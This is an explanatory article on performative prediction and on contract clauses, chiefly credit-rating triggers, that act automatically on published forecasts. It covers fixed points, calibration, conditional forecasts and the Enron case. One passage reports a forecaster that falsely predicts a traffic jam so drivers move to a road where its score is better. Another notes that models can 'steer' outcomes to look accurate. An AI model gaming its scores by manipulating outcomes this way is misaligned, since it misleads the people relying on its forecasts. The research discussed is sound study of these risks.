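# Automatic contractual and algorithmic responses to published forecasts

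## What counts as an automatic response to a forecast

An automatic response to a forecast is an action that follows from the forecast by a fixed rule, without anyone first considering whether to take it. A computer program may apply the rule, or clerks may routinely apply one written into a contract. Lenders' credit models trigger such responses, as do some contract clauses tied to credit ratings, some trading programs and some welfare payments. These responses matter to the old problem of forecasts that change the events they predict. A forecaster may be able to influence a fast, rule-based response more easily than a considered one, and may also learn more easily that it has this influence. This possibility matters more now that many forecasters are trained AI systems.

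*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from earlier work in which a bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers. The model estimates a new applicant's probability of default from their financial details, and the bank's software acts on that estimate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that applicants who score under 0.20 get a loan at 9% interest and those at 0.20 or above get one at 14%. If an applicant scores 0.21, the software writes 14% into the contract without a loan officer looking at the file. For the next few years, the applicant makes larger repayments than someone who scored 0.19, and these are harder to keep up. If the applicant defaults, the estimate will look good, even though it helped cause the default.

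### Terms and notation

A *published forecast* is a stated probability, rating, score or estimate about an uncertain event, available to others who may act on it. Even a score that reaches only one lender's software counts as published. The definition relies on the distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in 1954 between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter the course of events (recounted in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

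A *machine consumer* is a program, or a contract clause carried out by routine, that responds to a published statement by a fixed rule. This *response rule* maps what the forecaster publishes to what the consumer does. A *trigger* is a response rule under which the consumer acts only if the forecast falls on one side of a threshold.

Let *p* be the published probability, *r(p)* the response, and *q(r(p))* the probability of the event after the response takes effect. For the applicant above, *p* is 0.21 and *r(p)* is an interest rate of 14%. If the chance of default is 0.25 at that rate and 0.18 at the lower rate, then raising the forecast by 0.02, from 0.19 to 0.21, raises the chance of default by 0.07.

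Most of the theoretical literature combines these two steps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the outcome as a function of the prediction, and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) does the same with probabilities. A single function is enough for asking whether a forecast will come true after publication, but it is less helpful for asking what automation changes, because automation fixes *r* and leaves *q* unchanged. For example, software can make a bank's reaction to a score perfectly regular without making borrowers any more sensitive to interest rates.

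### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced this sense of the term. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the worry about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that invalidated it. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in the 1950s that a public forecast can still come true if outcomes vary continuously with it.

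The 2020 paper carried the idea over to trained models. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source which the model cannot disturb. Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and introduced a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. A model's error then depends on θ twice, once through its predictions and once through the world those predictions produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model θ, deployed where an older model φ has been in use, into two parts:

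error of θ on its own data = error of θ on φ's data + (error of θ on its own data − error of θ on φ's data)

The equation is a tautology, as they say, but it shows two ways to predict well. A developer can reduce the first term by fitting current conditions better, which they call *learning*. Deployment can also shrink the term in brackets by moving the world to a state where errors are smaller, which they call *steering*. For example, a borrower with an even chance of default is hard to predict, but charging that borrower a ruinous interest rate makes the forecast "will default" much more likely to be correct.

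A forecaster's record of accuracy doesn't show whether the forecasts influenced events. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that efficient methods can always predict social events accurately, regardless of how the predictions influence the data, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

The field is now sizeable but still mostly theoretical. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviewed 84 works on it. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that most experiments take an existing dataset and add a made-up rule for how people react to the model. They know of no work that built a distribution map by deploying successive models in the real world and recording the results. They say this is difficult because each deployment reveals the reaction to only one model, the reaction can take years, and gathering the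 data may be expensive or unethical. Evidence of how real machine consumers behave therefore has to come mainly from finance, law and public administration.

### Latency, determinism, effect size and shape

*Latency* is the time between publication and the response. The distribution map does not specify it. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the formalism assumes only that the data settle into a new pattern at some point after deployment. Traffic may settle within hours of navigation systems recommending new routes, while loan applicants may need years to work out how a lender's model treats them. Latency is also separate from the time the outcome takes. The bank's software sets the interest rate at once, but any default comes years later. When latency is short, people have little time to catch a mistaken forecast before it has consequences.

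*Determinism* means that the same forecast always produces the same response. The software gives 14% to every applicant who scores 0.21, where a loan officer might make exceptions. The outcome can still be random even when the response is deterministic. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, model the outcome as a weighted coin toss whose weighting depends on the individual and on the prediction made about them. A fixed rule may also take other inputs, such as the size of the loan, in which case nobody can work out the response from the forecast alone.

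*Effect size* is how far the response moves the predicted outcome, compared with what would have happened under a different forecast or none. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a parameter α, which is zero in the ordinary case where the forecast has no effect on the event. A response can make the predicted outcome more or less likely, and Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient has a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient may die as a result, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that a discharged patient has a high chance of returning, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the forecast self-defeating. They also distinguish the strength of an influence, which corresponds to effect size, from its impact, meaning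 how serious its consequences are. A recommendation system may have a large effect on which video someone watches and do little harm, while a small effect on a decision about intensive care could lead to deaths.

*Shape* is the difference between a gradual response and a threshold. Oesterheld and colleagues give a gradual example, in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is

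f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 1/10)(p − 3/5)(p − 9/10)

In this example, a published 30% yields an actual probability of about 25%, and a published 80% yields about 82%. Readers react strongly, but a slightly different forecast always has a slightly different effect. A trigger responds only when the forecast crosses a threshold. Moving the loan applicant's score from 0.12 to 0.17 changes nothing, but moving it from 0.199 to 0.200 changes the interest rate by five percentage points. Perdomo and colleagues' *sensitivity* condition, on which many results about retraining depend, caps the change in the data at a fixed multiple of the change in the model. When the forecast itself is what varies, a jump at a threshold breaks any such cap, because even the smallest step across the threshold has the full effect. The jump also determines whether a forecast can be a *fixed point*, one that is still correct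 after the responses to it. A market with many triggers at scattered thresholds may still respond in a way that looks gradual, even though each contract's response is a jump.

### From programs to free readers

The bank's software acts alone. People wrote its rule and could switch it off, but nobody decides the individual case.

A contract can produce a nearly automatic response without any software. For example, a loan agreement may raise the borrower's interest rate whenever a rating agency lowers the borrower's credit rating. After a downgrade, the borrower automatically owes more, even if the lender does not notice. Payment is likely but not automatic, because the borrower may fail to pay or dispute the bill in court.

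Other contracts give one party a right to act. A downgrade might entitle a bank to make a *collateral call*, a demand that the other party hand over cash or securities to back what it may owe. The bank can call at once, wait, ask for less than the full amount or bargain for something else. To an outsider, a demand made under such a clause looks much like a payment that fell due automatically, but the difference affects how much of the 2008 crisis at the American insurer AIG counts as automatic.

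An official may fail to respond to a forecast even when the law requires a response. The trustees of Medicare, the American public health insurance program mainly for people over 65, issue a "funding warning" when their projections meet a test set in statute, and the President must then propose legislation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger*, the trustees issued warnings in every annual report from 2007 to 2013 and again from 2018 to 2021. Those eleven warnings had produced one presidential proposal and no legislation. AARP, an American organization for older people, reported that the trustees' 2026 report triggered the warning for the ninth year in a row.

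The least automatic responses come from people who are free to ignore the forecast, such as a depositor reading a newspaper or a driver using a navigation app. Their responses can still be predictable. No rule binds drivers, yet enough of them take the recommended route to congest it, and thousands of drivers together can be more predictable than one President under a statutory duty. A response is automatic if no one could have chosen otherwise in that case. Whether a forecaster could have counted on the response depends more on the record of past responses than on the wording of the rule.

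### Forecasts, reports, statistics and prices

A forecast is a statement about an event whose outcome is still undecided when the statement is published. Automated systems also use many statements that are not forecasts. A *report* is a statement that something has happened. A *statistic* is a measurement of a past period, such as last month's inflation. A *price* is a record of the terms of a trade. It may reflect what traders expect, and people do read betting-market prices as probabilities, but it is not an assertion.

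Either a measurement or a forecast can trigger one British benefit. According to the government's guide *Cold Weather Payment*, people on certain benefits get £25, without applying, for each seven-day period in which the average temperature in their area "is recorded as, or forecast to be" zero degrees Celsius or below. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the scheme, and DWP's *Cold Weather Payments* names the weather stations of the Met Office, the national weather service, as the source of the figures for each postcode district. A forecast triggers the same payment as a recorded temperature, although the forecast week may turn out mild.

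Because the same machinery often handles all these inputs, a case that involves no forecast can still be informative. One example is the hoax tweet of 2013 about explosions at the White House. When a true report of a disaster moves share prices, it is hard to separate the effect of the disaster from the effect of its publication. When the report is false, there is no disaster, so the publication caused any price movements in the minutes that followed. That is good evidence about the first step, *r*, because it can show that programs act on published words, how fast they do it and how little they check. It provides no evidence about the second step, because the false report concerned a past event, which selling shares could not affect. It also does not establish that the same programs would treat "there is a 70% chance of an attack" as they treat "there has been an attack". A hoax is also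 a poor guide to how much accuracy a forecaster could gain by exploiting the machines, since the hoaxer made no forecast.

### Influence needs both steps

The Cold Weather Payment is about as automatic as a response to a forecast can be, but it has no effect on the weather. In the notation above, *r* changes sharply at zero degrees and *q* is flat, so a weather forecaster could not use the payment rule to make forecasts more accurate. The payments may well affect how much fuel people burn, however. If a rule tied them to a published forecast of household gas use, that forecast could affect the gas use it predicts. Whether a forecast has influence depends on which event it is about as well as on who acts on it.

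The first step can also be missing. An accurate estimate that a bank is close to a run has no effect if it is never released, even if depositors are nervous. When both steps exist, either can be weak. Kim and Perdomo describe American school districts that use a model's estimate of each student's chance of graduating to decide who gets extra help. The estimate affects graduation only if the district acts on it and the help works.

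A match between forecasts and outcomes does not establish that both steps occurred. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as a partial mediator, meaning that an individual's characteristics affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction a model bases on them. A borrower with large debts and an irregular income will tend to get a high risk score and to default, whatever rate the bank charges. High scores would go with defaults even if every applicant paid the same rate, so the match is little help in estimating how much the higher rate contributed to defaults.

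## How a trigger threshold makes forecasts true, false or impossible

A forecast can change the probability of an event and still be correct, as long as the forecaster allows for the change. Let *f(p)* stand for *q(r(p))*, the probability of the event after people and machines have responded to a published forecast of *p*. A forecast is a fixed point when

f(p) = p

For instance, if a forecaster publishes a probability of 30% and the responses to the forecast bring the actual probability to 30%, the forecast is correct, even if the probability would have been 20% without it.

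### The 1954 theorem and its premises

Such a forecast seems impossible to find at first, because each revision can change the probability again. A forecaster who expects a 20% chance of a bank run, and knows that publishing this figure will raise the chance to 25%, might publish 25% instead. That could raise the chance to 28%, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani's *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) identifies this infinite regress as the source of the belief that correct public forecasts might be impossible.

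In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) avoided the regress by asking only whether a correct forecast exists. They studied a commodity whose price depends partly on the price that suppliers expect. In the same year, Simon studied election forecasts that draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument for a single probability as a drawing exercise. The published probability runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting probability up the side, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of *f* starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

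The argument assumes that the outcome is bounded, which a probability always is, and that *f* is continuous. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that finding the correct forecast also requires knowing the whole of *f*, including how far people will believe the forecast, so the forecaster may never find a correct forecast even when one exists. A contract clause removes part of this difficulty, because anyone with a copy can look up the threshold and the clause applies whether or not anyone believes the forecast. The forecaster still has to estimate *q*, the effect of the response.

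Critics of the theorem have mostly attacked its assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) for the view that continuous reactions are so unrealistic that the theorem rarely applies. The cosmologist John Barrow argued in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that the mathematics cannot apply to discrete things like choices. This objection is weak for a large electorate, where voters who switch at slightly different forecasts move the result in steps too small to matter, but much stronger for a loan contract with one clause and one threshold.

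Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even without a trigger, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### A trigger with two correct forecasts

Suppose a company has a 6% chance of defaulting within a year (the numbers in this example and the next two are invented). Its loan contract obliges it to hand over cash as collateral if a rating firm's published estimate reaches 8%. Losing the cash would raise the chance of default to 11%. So

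f(p) = 6% if p is below 8%, and 11% if p is 8% or more

If the rating firm publishes a risk of 6%, nothing happens and the forecast is correct. If it publishes 11%, the company hands over the cash and the forecast is also correct. Any other forecast is wrong. For example, publishing 7% leaves the risk at 6%, and publishing 8% raises it to 11%.

Both forecasts can be correct only because the threshold lies between the two risks, as it does in economists' models of credit-rating feedback. If the threshold were 5%, a forecast of 6% would set off the demand, and only 11% would be correct. If it were 12%, neither forecast would set off the demand, and only 6% would be correct.

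Gradual responses can also produce several correct forecasts. In the bank-run formula that Oesterheld and colleagues use, 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct, so accuracy cannot settle which one to publish. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that people may bring about a bad outcome if acting on the forecast is in each person's own interest, so their reluctance to cause that outcome is only a weak check against the worse fixed points. The paper's example of a fixed point is a model that predicts a fall in the stock market and so causes a sell-off. Under the collateral clause, reluctance is no check at all, because the company owes the cash whether or not anyone likes the result.

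### A trigger with no correct forecast

Now suppose the company starts with a 12% chance of default. A forecast of 8% or more obliges its owners to put in new capital, a precaution that cuts the chance to 3%:

f(p) = 12% if p is below 8%, and 3% if p is 8% or more

Any forecast below 8% is too low, because the risk stays at 12%, and any forecast of 8% or more is too high, because the risk falls to 3%. The most accurate forecast is just under 8%, which is about four points too low and leaves the company without the capital. A rating firm that wants the company to survive has to publish a figure at least five points too high.

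In the drawing of the square, the curve starts above the diagonal and drops straight below it at 8%. In the collateral example the curve jumps up instead, and a single trigger that raises the risk always leaves at least one correct forecast. If the risk without the trigger is below the threshold, that risk is a correct forecast. Otherwise, the higher risk with the trigger is above the threshold and is a correct forecast.

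### What a gradual precaution changes

Suppose instead that the owners put in more capital the higher the forecast is. The cut in risk is nothing at a forecast of 4%, grows in a straight line to nine points at 12%, and stays at nine points beyond that. Between 4% and 12%, with everything in percentage points,

f(p) = 12 − (9/8)(p − 4)

Setting this equal to *p* gives 16.5 ÷ 2.125, or about 7.8%. At that forecast, the new capital lowers the original 12% by about 4.2 points, to 7.8%.

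| Published forecast | Risk under the collateral demand | Risk under the capital trigger | Risk under gradual capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 12% | 9.8% |
| 7% | 6% | 12% | 8.6% |
| 8% | 11% | 3% | 7.5% |
| 11% | 11% | 3% | 4.1% |
| 12% | 11% | 3% | 3% |

The gradual rule makes a correct forecast possible again, but it can leave the company at greater risk than the trigger would. After a published forecast of 8%, the risk is 7.5% under the gradual rule and 3% under the trigger.

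A forecaster also could not find the 7.8% by trial and correction. Someone who publishes 8% sees a default rate of 7.5%. Publishing 7.5% for the next batch of similar companies gives 8.06%, publishing that gives 7.43%, and the misses keep growing until the forecasts swing between 12% and 3%. They grow because each point added to the forecast takes more than a point off the risk. If the risk never moved by more than a fixed fraction, below one, of the change in the forecast, there would be exactly one correct forecast and repeated correction would approach it. Grunberg and Modigliani had proved only that a correct forecast exists. In a 1965 paper, they complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had taken their theorem to mean that a forecaster reaches a correct forecast after a series of falsified ones.

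### Calibrated forecasts without continuity

A forecaster with many similar cases can partly overcome the problem the capital trigger creates by varying the forecast. For example, if 900 companies each have a 12% risk of default, the forecaster can publish 7.99% for 500 of them, chosen at random, and 8% for the other 400. About 60 of the 500 and about 12 of the 400 then default. That is 72 companies, or 8% of the total, which almost exactly matches the average forecast.

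A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 8% happen 8% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The mixture above isn't calibrated in this strict sense, because the default rate is 12% among the 7.99% forecasts and 3% among the 8% ones. Perdomo instead defines calibration relative to a chosen collection of tests. Each test weights every case by its features and forecast, and the forecasts pass if the weighted forecast errors average roughly zero. In his general example the weights change continuously with the forecast, so moving a forecast from 7.99% to 8% barely changes its weight, and the mixture passes.

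He proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find forecasts that are accurate in this sense, however many jumps the response has, provided that the outcomes are bounded. Earlier results mostly assumed smooth responses.

In one version of this feedback method, the forecaster keeps a tally of past errors, giving more weight to those whose case and forecast resemble the current case and candidate forecast, and publishes a value that makes the tally zero. Under the capital trigger, defaults exceed forecasts just below 8% and fall short of those just above it, so the forecasts should settle around the threshold. After many rounds, the final predictor uses a rule chosen at random from those the forecaster used in earlier rounds. Its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes about four times as many. A consumer lender could collect that many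 cases, but someone forecasting whether one particular government will default could not.

Calibrated forecasts can also lead to more defaults. If the forecaster had published 8% for all 900 companies, every one would have received new capital and about 27 would have defaulted, compared with 72 under the calibrated mixture.

Perdomo gives an example in which calibrated forecasts are almost useless. The event's true probability is one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or less, and one point below any forecast over 50%. No single forecast is correct, but an even mixture of 50% and a slightly higher figure passes every continuous test. These forecasts barely vary while the event happens about half the time, so they explain none of the variance in outcomes. Their average squared error is about 0.25, no better than guessing the result of a fair coin toss. A forecaster who published 0%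 would see the event 1% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.01.

Publishing 100% would be just as accurate, since the event would then happen 99% of the time. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must both steer outcomes and match them. But if the event is a default, the choice between these two forecasts changes the number of defaults by 98 in every hundred cases. Since they are equally accurate, that choice has to be based on some other goal.

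### Forecasting each response separately

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij suggest publishing a separate forecast for each possible response. For the capital trigger, the forecaster would publish "12% without new capital, 3% with it". Both figures are correct whatever the owners do, and publishing them changes neither. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

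A contract clause that needs a single number could use the forecast for the case where nobody acts on the clause, so that each contract would have only one correct forecast. That forecast is 12% for the capital trigger, so the owners would have to add capital, and 6% for the collateral clause, so the company would keep its cash.

The hard part is listing the right conditions. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the listed responses, and no hidden factor may influence both the responses and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, for someone who knows only which things can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when both requirements are met.

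They concede it may be hard to justify in practice. A published default estimate might set off a collateral clause, but suppliers and other lenders may see it too. With ten parties who each either act or don't, the forecaster would need 1,024 forecasts. If the parties can also choose how much collateral to demand, the possibilities form a continuous range, which the theory doesn't cover. Hidden factors are likely wherever people have discretion. A bank that demands collateral only from customers it privately distrusts will see many of them default, partly because its suspicions were right.

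Some of the conditional forecasts will also go untested. If the owners always add capital, nobody learns whether 12% was right. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who exploits this by wrongly predicting a terrible jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict. Drivers switch to a more predictable road, where the forecaster scores well, and the false forecast doesn't lower the forecaster's score because it is never tested.

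Researchers forecasting Covid-19 in Germany and Poland took a simpler approach. They forecast only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect. This helps less when machines use the forecasts, because they may respond within seconds.

### Accuracy and harm

A forecaster's accuracy does not determine whether it does harm or good. In the collateral example, a rating firm that publishes 11% for every such company is perfectly calibrated but causes five extra defaults per hundred companies. Under the capital trigger, a forecast of 12% turns out nine points too high but prevents nine defaults per hundred.

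van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical medical case. A hospital wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, however, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model separates long survivors from short ones even better than before. In the study's simulations, harm of this kind arose with treatment effects in a realistic range.

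A change in this ability to separate patients is, by itself, a poor guide to whether using the model helps or harms them. For a simple case with two groups of patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight combinations of old policy, type of outcome and change in the model's performance. Improved performance goes with harm in two combinations and with benefit in two, and the same is true of worse performance.

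They do prove that if a model is well calibrated on data from both before and after people began acting on its forecasts, then its use has not changed the outcomes. The forecast of 11% would fail this check, because only 6% of such companies defaulted before the rating firm began publishing. The check requires records from a time when nobody acted on the forecasts, and a lender whose contracts have always depended on them has no such records.

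## Contract clauses that act on credit ratings

A credit rating is a published forecast of whether a borrower will repay its debts, expressed as a grade. At Standard & Poor's (S&P), an American rating agency, the grades run from AAA for the safest borrowers down to D for those in default. Its rival Moody's uses a similar scale from Aaa to C. Each step is a *notch*, and investors call grades of BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or better *investment grade*. *Performance-Sensitive Debt* (Manso, Strulovici and Tchistyi, 2010) explains that S&P grades borrowers by their probability of default, while Moody's also considers how much lenders would recover after a default.

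Lenders write ratings into contracts because anyone can look one up at almost no cost and neither party produces it. If the contract referred to "the borrower's financial health" instead, the parties could argue about what that meant. The rating isn't wholly independent, though, because the borrower usually pays the agency for it.

### What each clause does

Moody's (2002) surveyed American companies about their *rating triggers*, the clauses that take effect when a rating changes. Of the 771 respondents rated Ba1 (one notch below investment grade) or higher, 675 had at least one. They reported 2,819 triggers with 3,681 effects, since one trigger can have several effects as the rating falls. The table shows how four common types usually work, although the wording varies between contracts.

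| Clause | Share of effects | What the downgrade does by itself | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral or other security | 21.6% | Raises the amount the other party may claim | Whether to demand it, and how much |
| Interest step-up | 21.1% | Raises the interest rate | Nothing, though the borrower may fail to pay |
| Termination | 8.5% | Gives the other party a right to end the contract | Whether to end it |
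| Default or early repayment | 12.3% | Gives lenders a right to their money back | Whether to insist on it |

Interest step-ups are the most automatic of these clauses. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) gives the example of a $2.25 billion credit line that Walt Disney took out in 2005. Disney would pay 0.13 percentage points over a benchmark rate if S&P rated it A or A+ and 0.14 points if S&P rated it A-, rising to 0.30 points at BBB- or worse. A downgrade from A+ to A would therefore cost nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would cost up to $225,000 a year.

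Early repayment clauses can do far more damage. Northern Border Partners, an American company, had to offer to buy back $475 million of notes if either agency rated it below investment grade. The noteholders could decline, but merely making the offer would have put the company in default on a separate bank loan.

Some clauses give a bank the right to replace a company that collects payments on behalf of investors if the company's rating falls too far. Others change which lenders get paid first. Under a $1 billion credit agreement, Motorola's lenders would have gained a claim on its inventories and unpaid customer bills if its rating fell below Baa2 or BBB. As Moody's pointed out, such a claim leaves less for other lenders, so the agency may have to further downgrade the debt owed to them.

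Moody's found that the most severe triggers often take effect when a company loses its investment-grade rating. A one-notch downgrade to below investment grade can therefore set off many of them at once.

### How a downgrade changes the collateral due

Collateral clauses are common in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or an oil price. One party's *exposure* is what it would lose if the other defaulted today. The contract lets some of that exposure go unsecured, up to a threshold that shrinks as the rating falls:

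collateral due = exposure − threshold for the current rating, or zero if that is negative

Suppose a trading partner has a $1 billion exposure to a company, and the threshold is $750 million if the company is rated AA- and $250 million if it is rated A. At AA-, the company owes $250 million in collateral. If an agency downgrades the company to A, it owes $750 million, even though the exposure hasn't changed. The company still owns the extra $500 million and may get it back, but it can't use the money to pay anyone else in the meantime.

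The response also depends on the exposure. With an exposure of $600 million, the same downgrade raises the collateral from zero to $350 million, and at $200 million it has no effect. A rating agency that knows the thresholds but not the exposure can't calculate how much cash its downgrade will tie up.

### Enron and the problem of circularity

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute article *Credit Cliff Dynamic When Rating Agencies Pull the Trigger*, rating triggers made a $690 million note repayable early and required Enron to repay, refinance or put up cash against another $3.9 billion. S&P said in January 2002 that triggers had "contributed significantly" to the default. They weren't the only cause, since Enron's rating also collapsed when its rival Dynegy withdrew from a planned merger.

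The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric had gone bankrupt earlier that year. The magazine CFO describes how a downgrade allowed banks to stop funding the utility's short-term debt. The utility then failed to repay that debt, which put it in default on several other kinds of debt. The defaults began with a published forecast, the downgrade, but they also depended on the banks using their right to stop lending.

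These cases left the agencies with a circular problem. A company with a dangerous trigger is more likely to default if its rating falls, which is a reason to give it a lower rating now, but lowering the rating may set off the trigger. In a report published days after Enron's collapse, S&P explained why triggers typically didn't affect its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense" (quoted in Manso 2011, *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*). Manso points out that this policy must produce inaccurate ratings, because two companies that differ only in their triggers will default at different times. S&P republished the report in 2004 with a correction saying that ratings could reflect triggers, though it still had questions about circularity.

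Moody's took a stricter approach in 2002. It said it would take into account every trigger it knew of, treat a refusal to disclose triggers as a bad sign, and check whether companies with the riskiest triggers could survive setting them off. It also said it would not hold back a downgrade to avoid the harm a trigger might do. An executive at Fitch, a third agency, took the same view in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Growing Prevalence of Ratings Triggers Won't Change How Fitch Evaluates Existing Deals* (2002).

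Rating agencies first had to find the triggers, because a contract can fix the response to a forecast without the forecaster knowing. Companies had disclosed only 22.5% of the triggers in their filings with the American securities regulator, and only 6.2% of the effects involving collateral or similar security. When they searched their contracts to answer Moody's, some companies found triggers they hadn't known about. The Global Treasurer's *Rating Triggers Widely Used In Europe But Overall Awareness Is Limited* (2002) also reported patchy disclosure among 345 European borrowers.

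### Manso's model of an accurate agency

Manso asked what happens when a rating agency knows about the triggers and cares only about accuracy. In his model, a company's interest bill rises as its rating falls. Its cash flow varies randomly, and everyone can see it. When cash flow doesn't cover the interest, the owners can put in their own money or let the company default, and they choose when to default to maximize the value of their shares. The agency sets the cash flow required for each grade, aiming to match each grade to a fixed range of default probabilities.

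If the agency demands more cash flow for each grade, the company pays more interest and its owners let it default sooner. If the owners let it default sooner, default becomes more likely at any given cash flow, so an accurate agency has to demand more for each grade. Because the two choices reinforce each other, Manso can prove that at least one combination is stable, with accurate ratings and owners who have no reason to change when they default. His proof doesn't need the continuity that Grunberg and Modigliani assumed.

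There may be several such combinations, or *equilibria*. To find the best one, Manso starts with owners who default as late as they ever would and works out which ratings would be accurate. He then works out when owners facing those ratings would default, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The result is what he calls the soft-rating-agency equilibrium, with high ratings, low interest and the lowest risk of default. Starting with owners who default as early as they ever would leads to the tough-rating-agency equilibrium, with low ratings, high interest and the highest risk. If both searches reach the same equilibrium, it is the only one. That always happens when the interest rate is fixed or when cash flow follows geometric Brownian motion, a standard random process that doesn't tend to return to an average level.

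Manso found three equilibria in an example where cash flow tends to return to a normal level. The company pays after-tax interest of 0.75 times that level with the higher of two ratings and 1.3 times with the lower. Ratings are equally accurate in the soft and tough equilibria, but if bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the company's assets, the expected cost of bankruptcy is close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10% of the company's value in the tough one.

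The 10% figure comes from an extreme clause, under which a low-rated company owes more interest than it normally earns. Ordinary step-ups are much milder. Manso and colleagues calculated the effect of charging one percentage point more interest at the worst rating than at the best, which is several times the gap in Disney's contract. The owners would default at an asset value only 3% higher than with fixed-rate debt of the same value.

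### How an agency ends up soft or tough

When both equilibria exist, an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the one with fewer defaults. Manso argues that a small fee, paid by the company for as long as it survives, could give the agency a reason. An agency that cares mainly about its reputation for accuracy would then choose the soft equilibrium. This is a limited defence of the usual practice of charging borrowers for ratings, and it holds only if the fee is too small to tempt the agency into inaccuracy.

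He is more critical of the stress tests that Moody's adopted. A company may fail the test because it couldn't survive a low rating, even though a high rating would be accurate if the agency maintained it. Downgrading the company for failing would then cause the default that the test was meant to warn of. But the tests still give an agency useful information, since a company's business may deteriorate for reasons unrelated to its rating.

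Competition between agencies can also determine whether the tough or the soft equilibrium holds. Suppose two agencies give a company high ratings and its contracts follow the lower of the two. If one agency switches to tough ratings, the interest rate rises and the owners default sooner, which makes the tough ratings accurate and the other agency's ratings wrong. Only the tough equilibrium therefore survives competition when contracts follow the lower rating, and only the soft one survives when they follow the higher. Manso cites a check of 50 randomly chosen loan contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and eight an average.

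A small shock, such as a slight rise in interest rates, can also eliminate the soft equilibrium. The accurate rating may then drop several notches at once, or the company may default immediately. Analysts call this a *credit cliff*. The agency can seem to outsiders to have noticed a problem late, even if every rating was accurate when published.

### Why borrowers and lenders use triggers

*Performance-sensitive debt* has an interest rate that depends on the borrower's condition, as measured by a credit rating or a financial ratio such as debt relative to cash flow. Manso and colleagues proved that if the rate rises as the borrowing company weakens, the company's owners default earlier than they would with fixed-rate debt that raised the same sum, because the interest bill is highest when they are deciding whether to keep the company going. However, the proof includes only taxes and the cost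 of bankruptcy, which leaves out most of the reasons for wanting such a clause.

One reason they suggest is that companies know more about their prospects than banks do. A company that expects to grow can show the bank that it is a better risk by accepting a clause that would be expensive for a company that doesn't. They tested this on 5,020 loans to public companies between 1995 and 2005, about 40% of which had performance-based pricing. After adjusting for differences between the companies and loans, they found that borrowers with such pricing were 20.1% more likely to be upgraded within a year and 22.9% less likely to be downgraded. These borrowers' return on assets was also more likely to grow, which wouldn't be explained by agencies being reluctant to downgrade them.

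Triggers may also improve companies' behaviour. Owners of a heavily indebted company may put off a worthwhile expansion because much of the gain would go to its lenders. Using a model, Bensoussan, Chevalier-Roignant and Rivera found in *Does Performance-Sensitive Debt mitigate Debt Overhang?* (2021) that performance-sensitive debt reduces this problem, and that a company trying to maximise its value could reasonably choose it. Agreeing the loan's price in advance also protects a borrower with few other lenders from a bank that might exploit its difficulties. In line with this, Adam and Streitz found that performance-sensitive loans were more common where the borrower had a long relationship with its lender and fewer alternatives.

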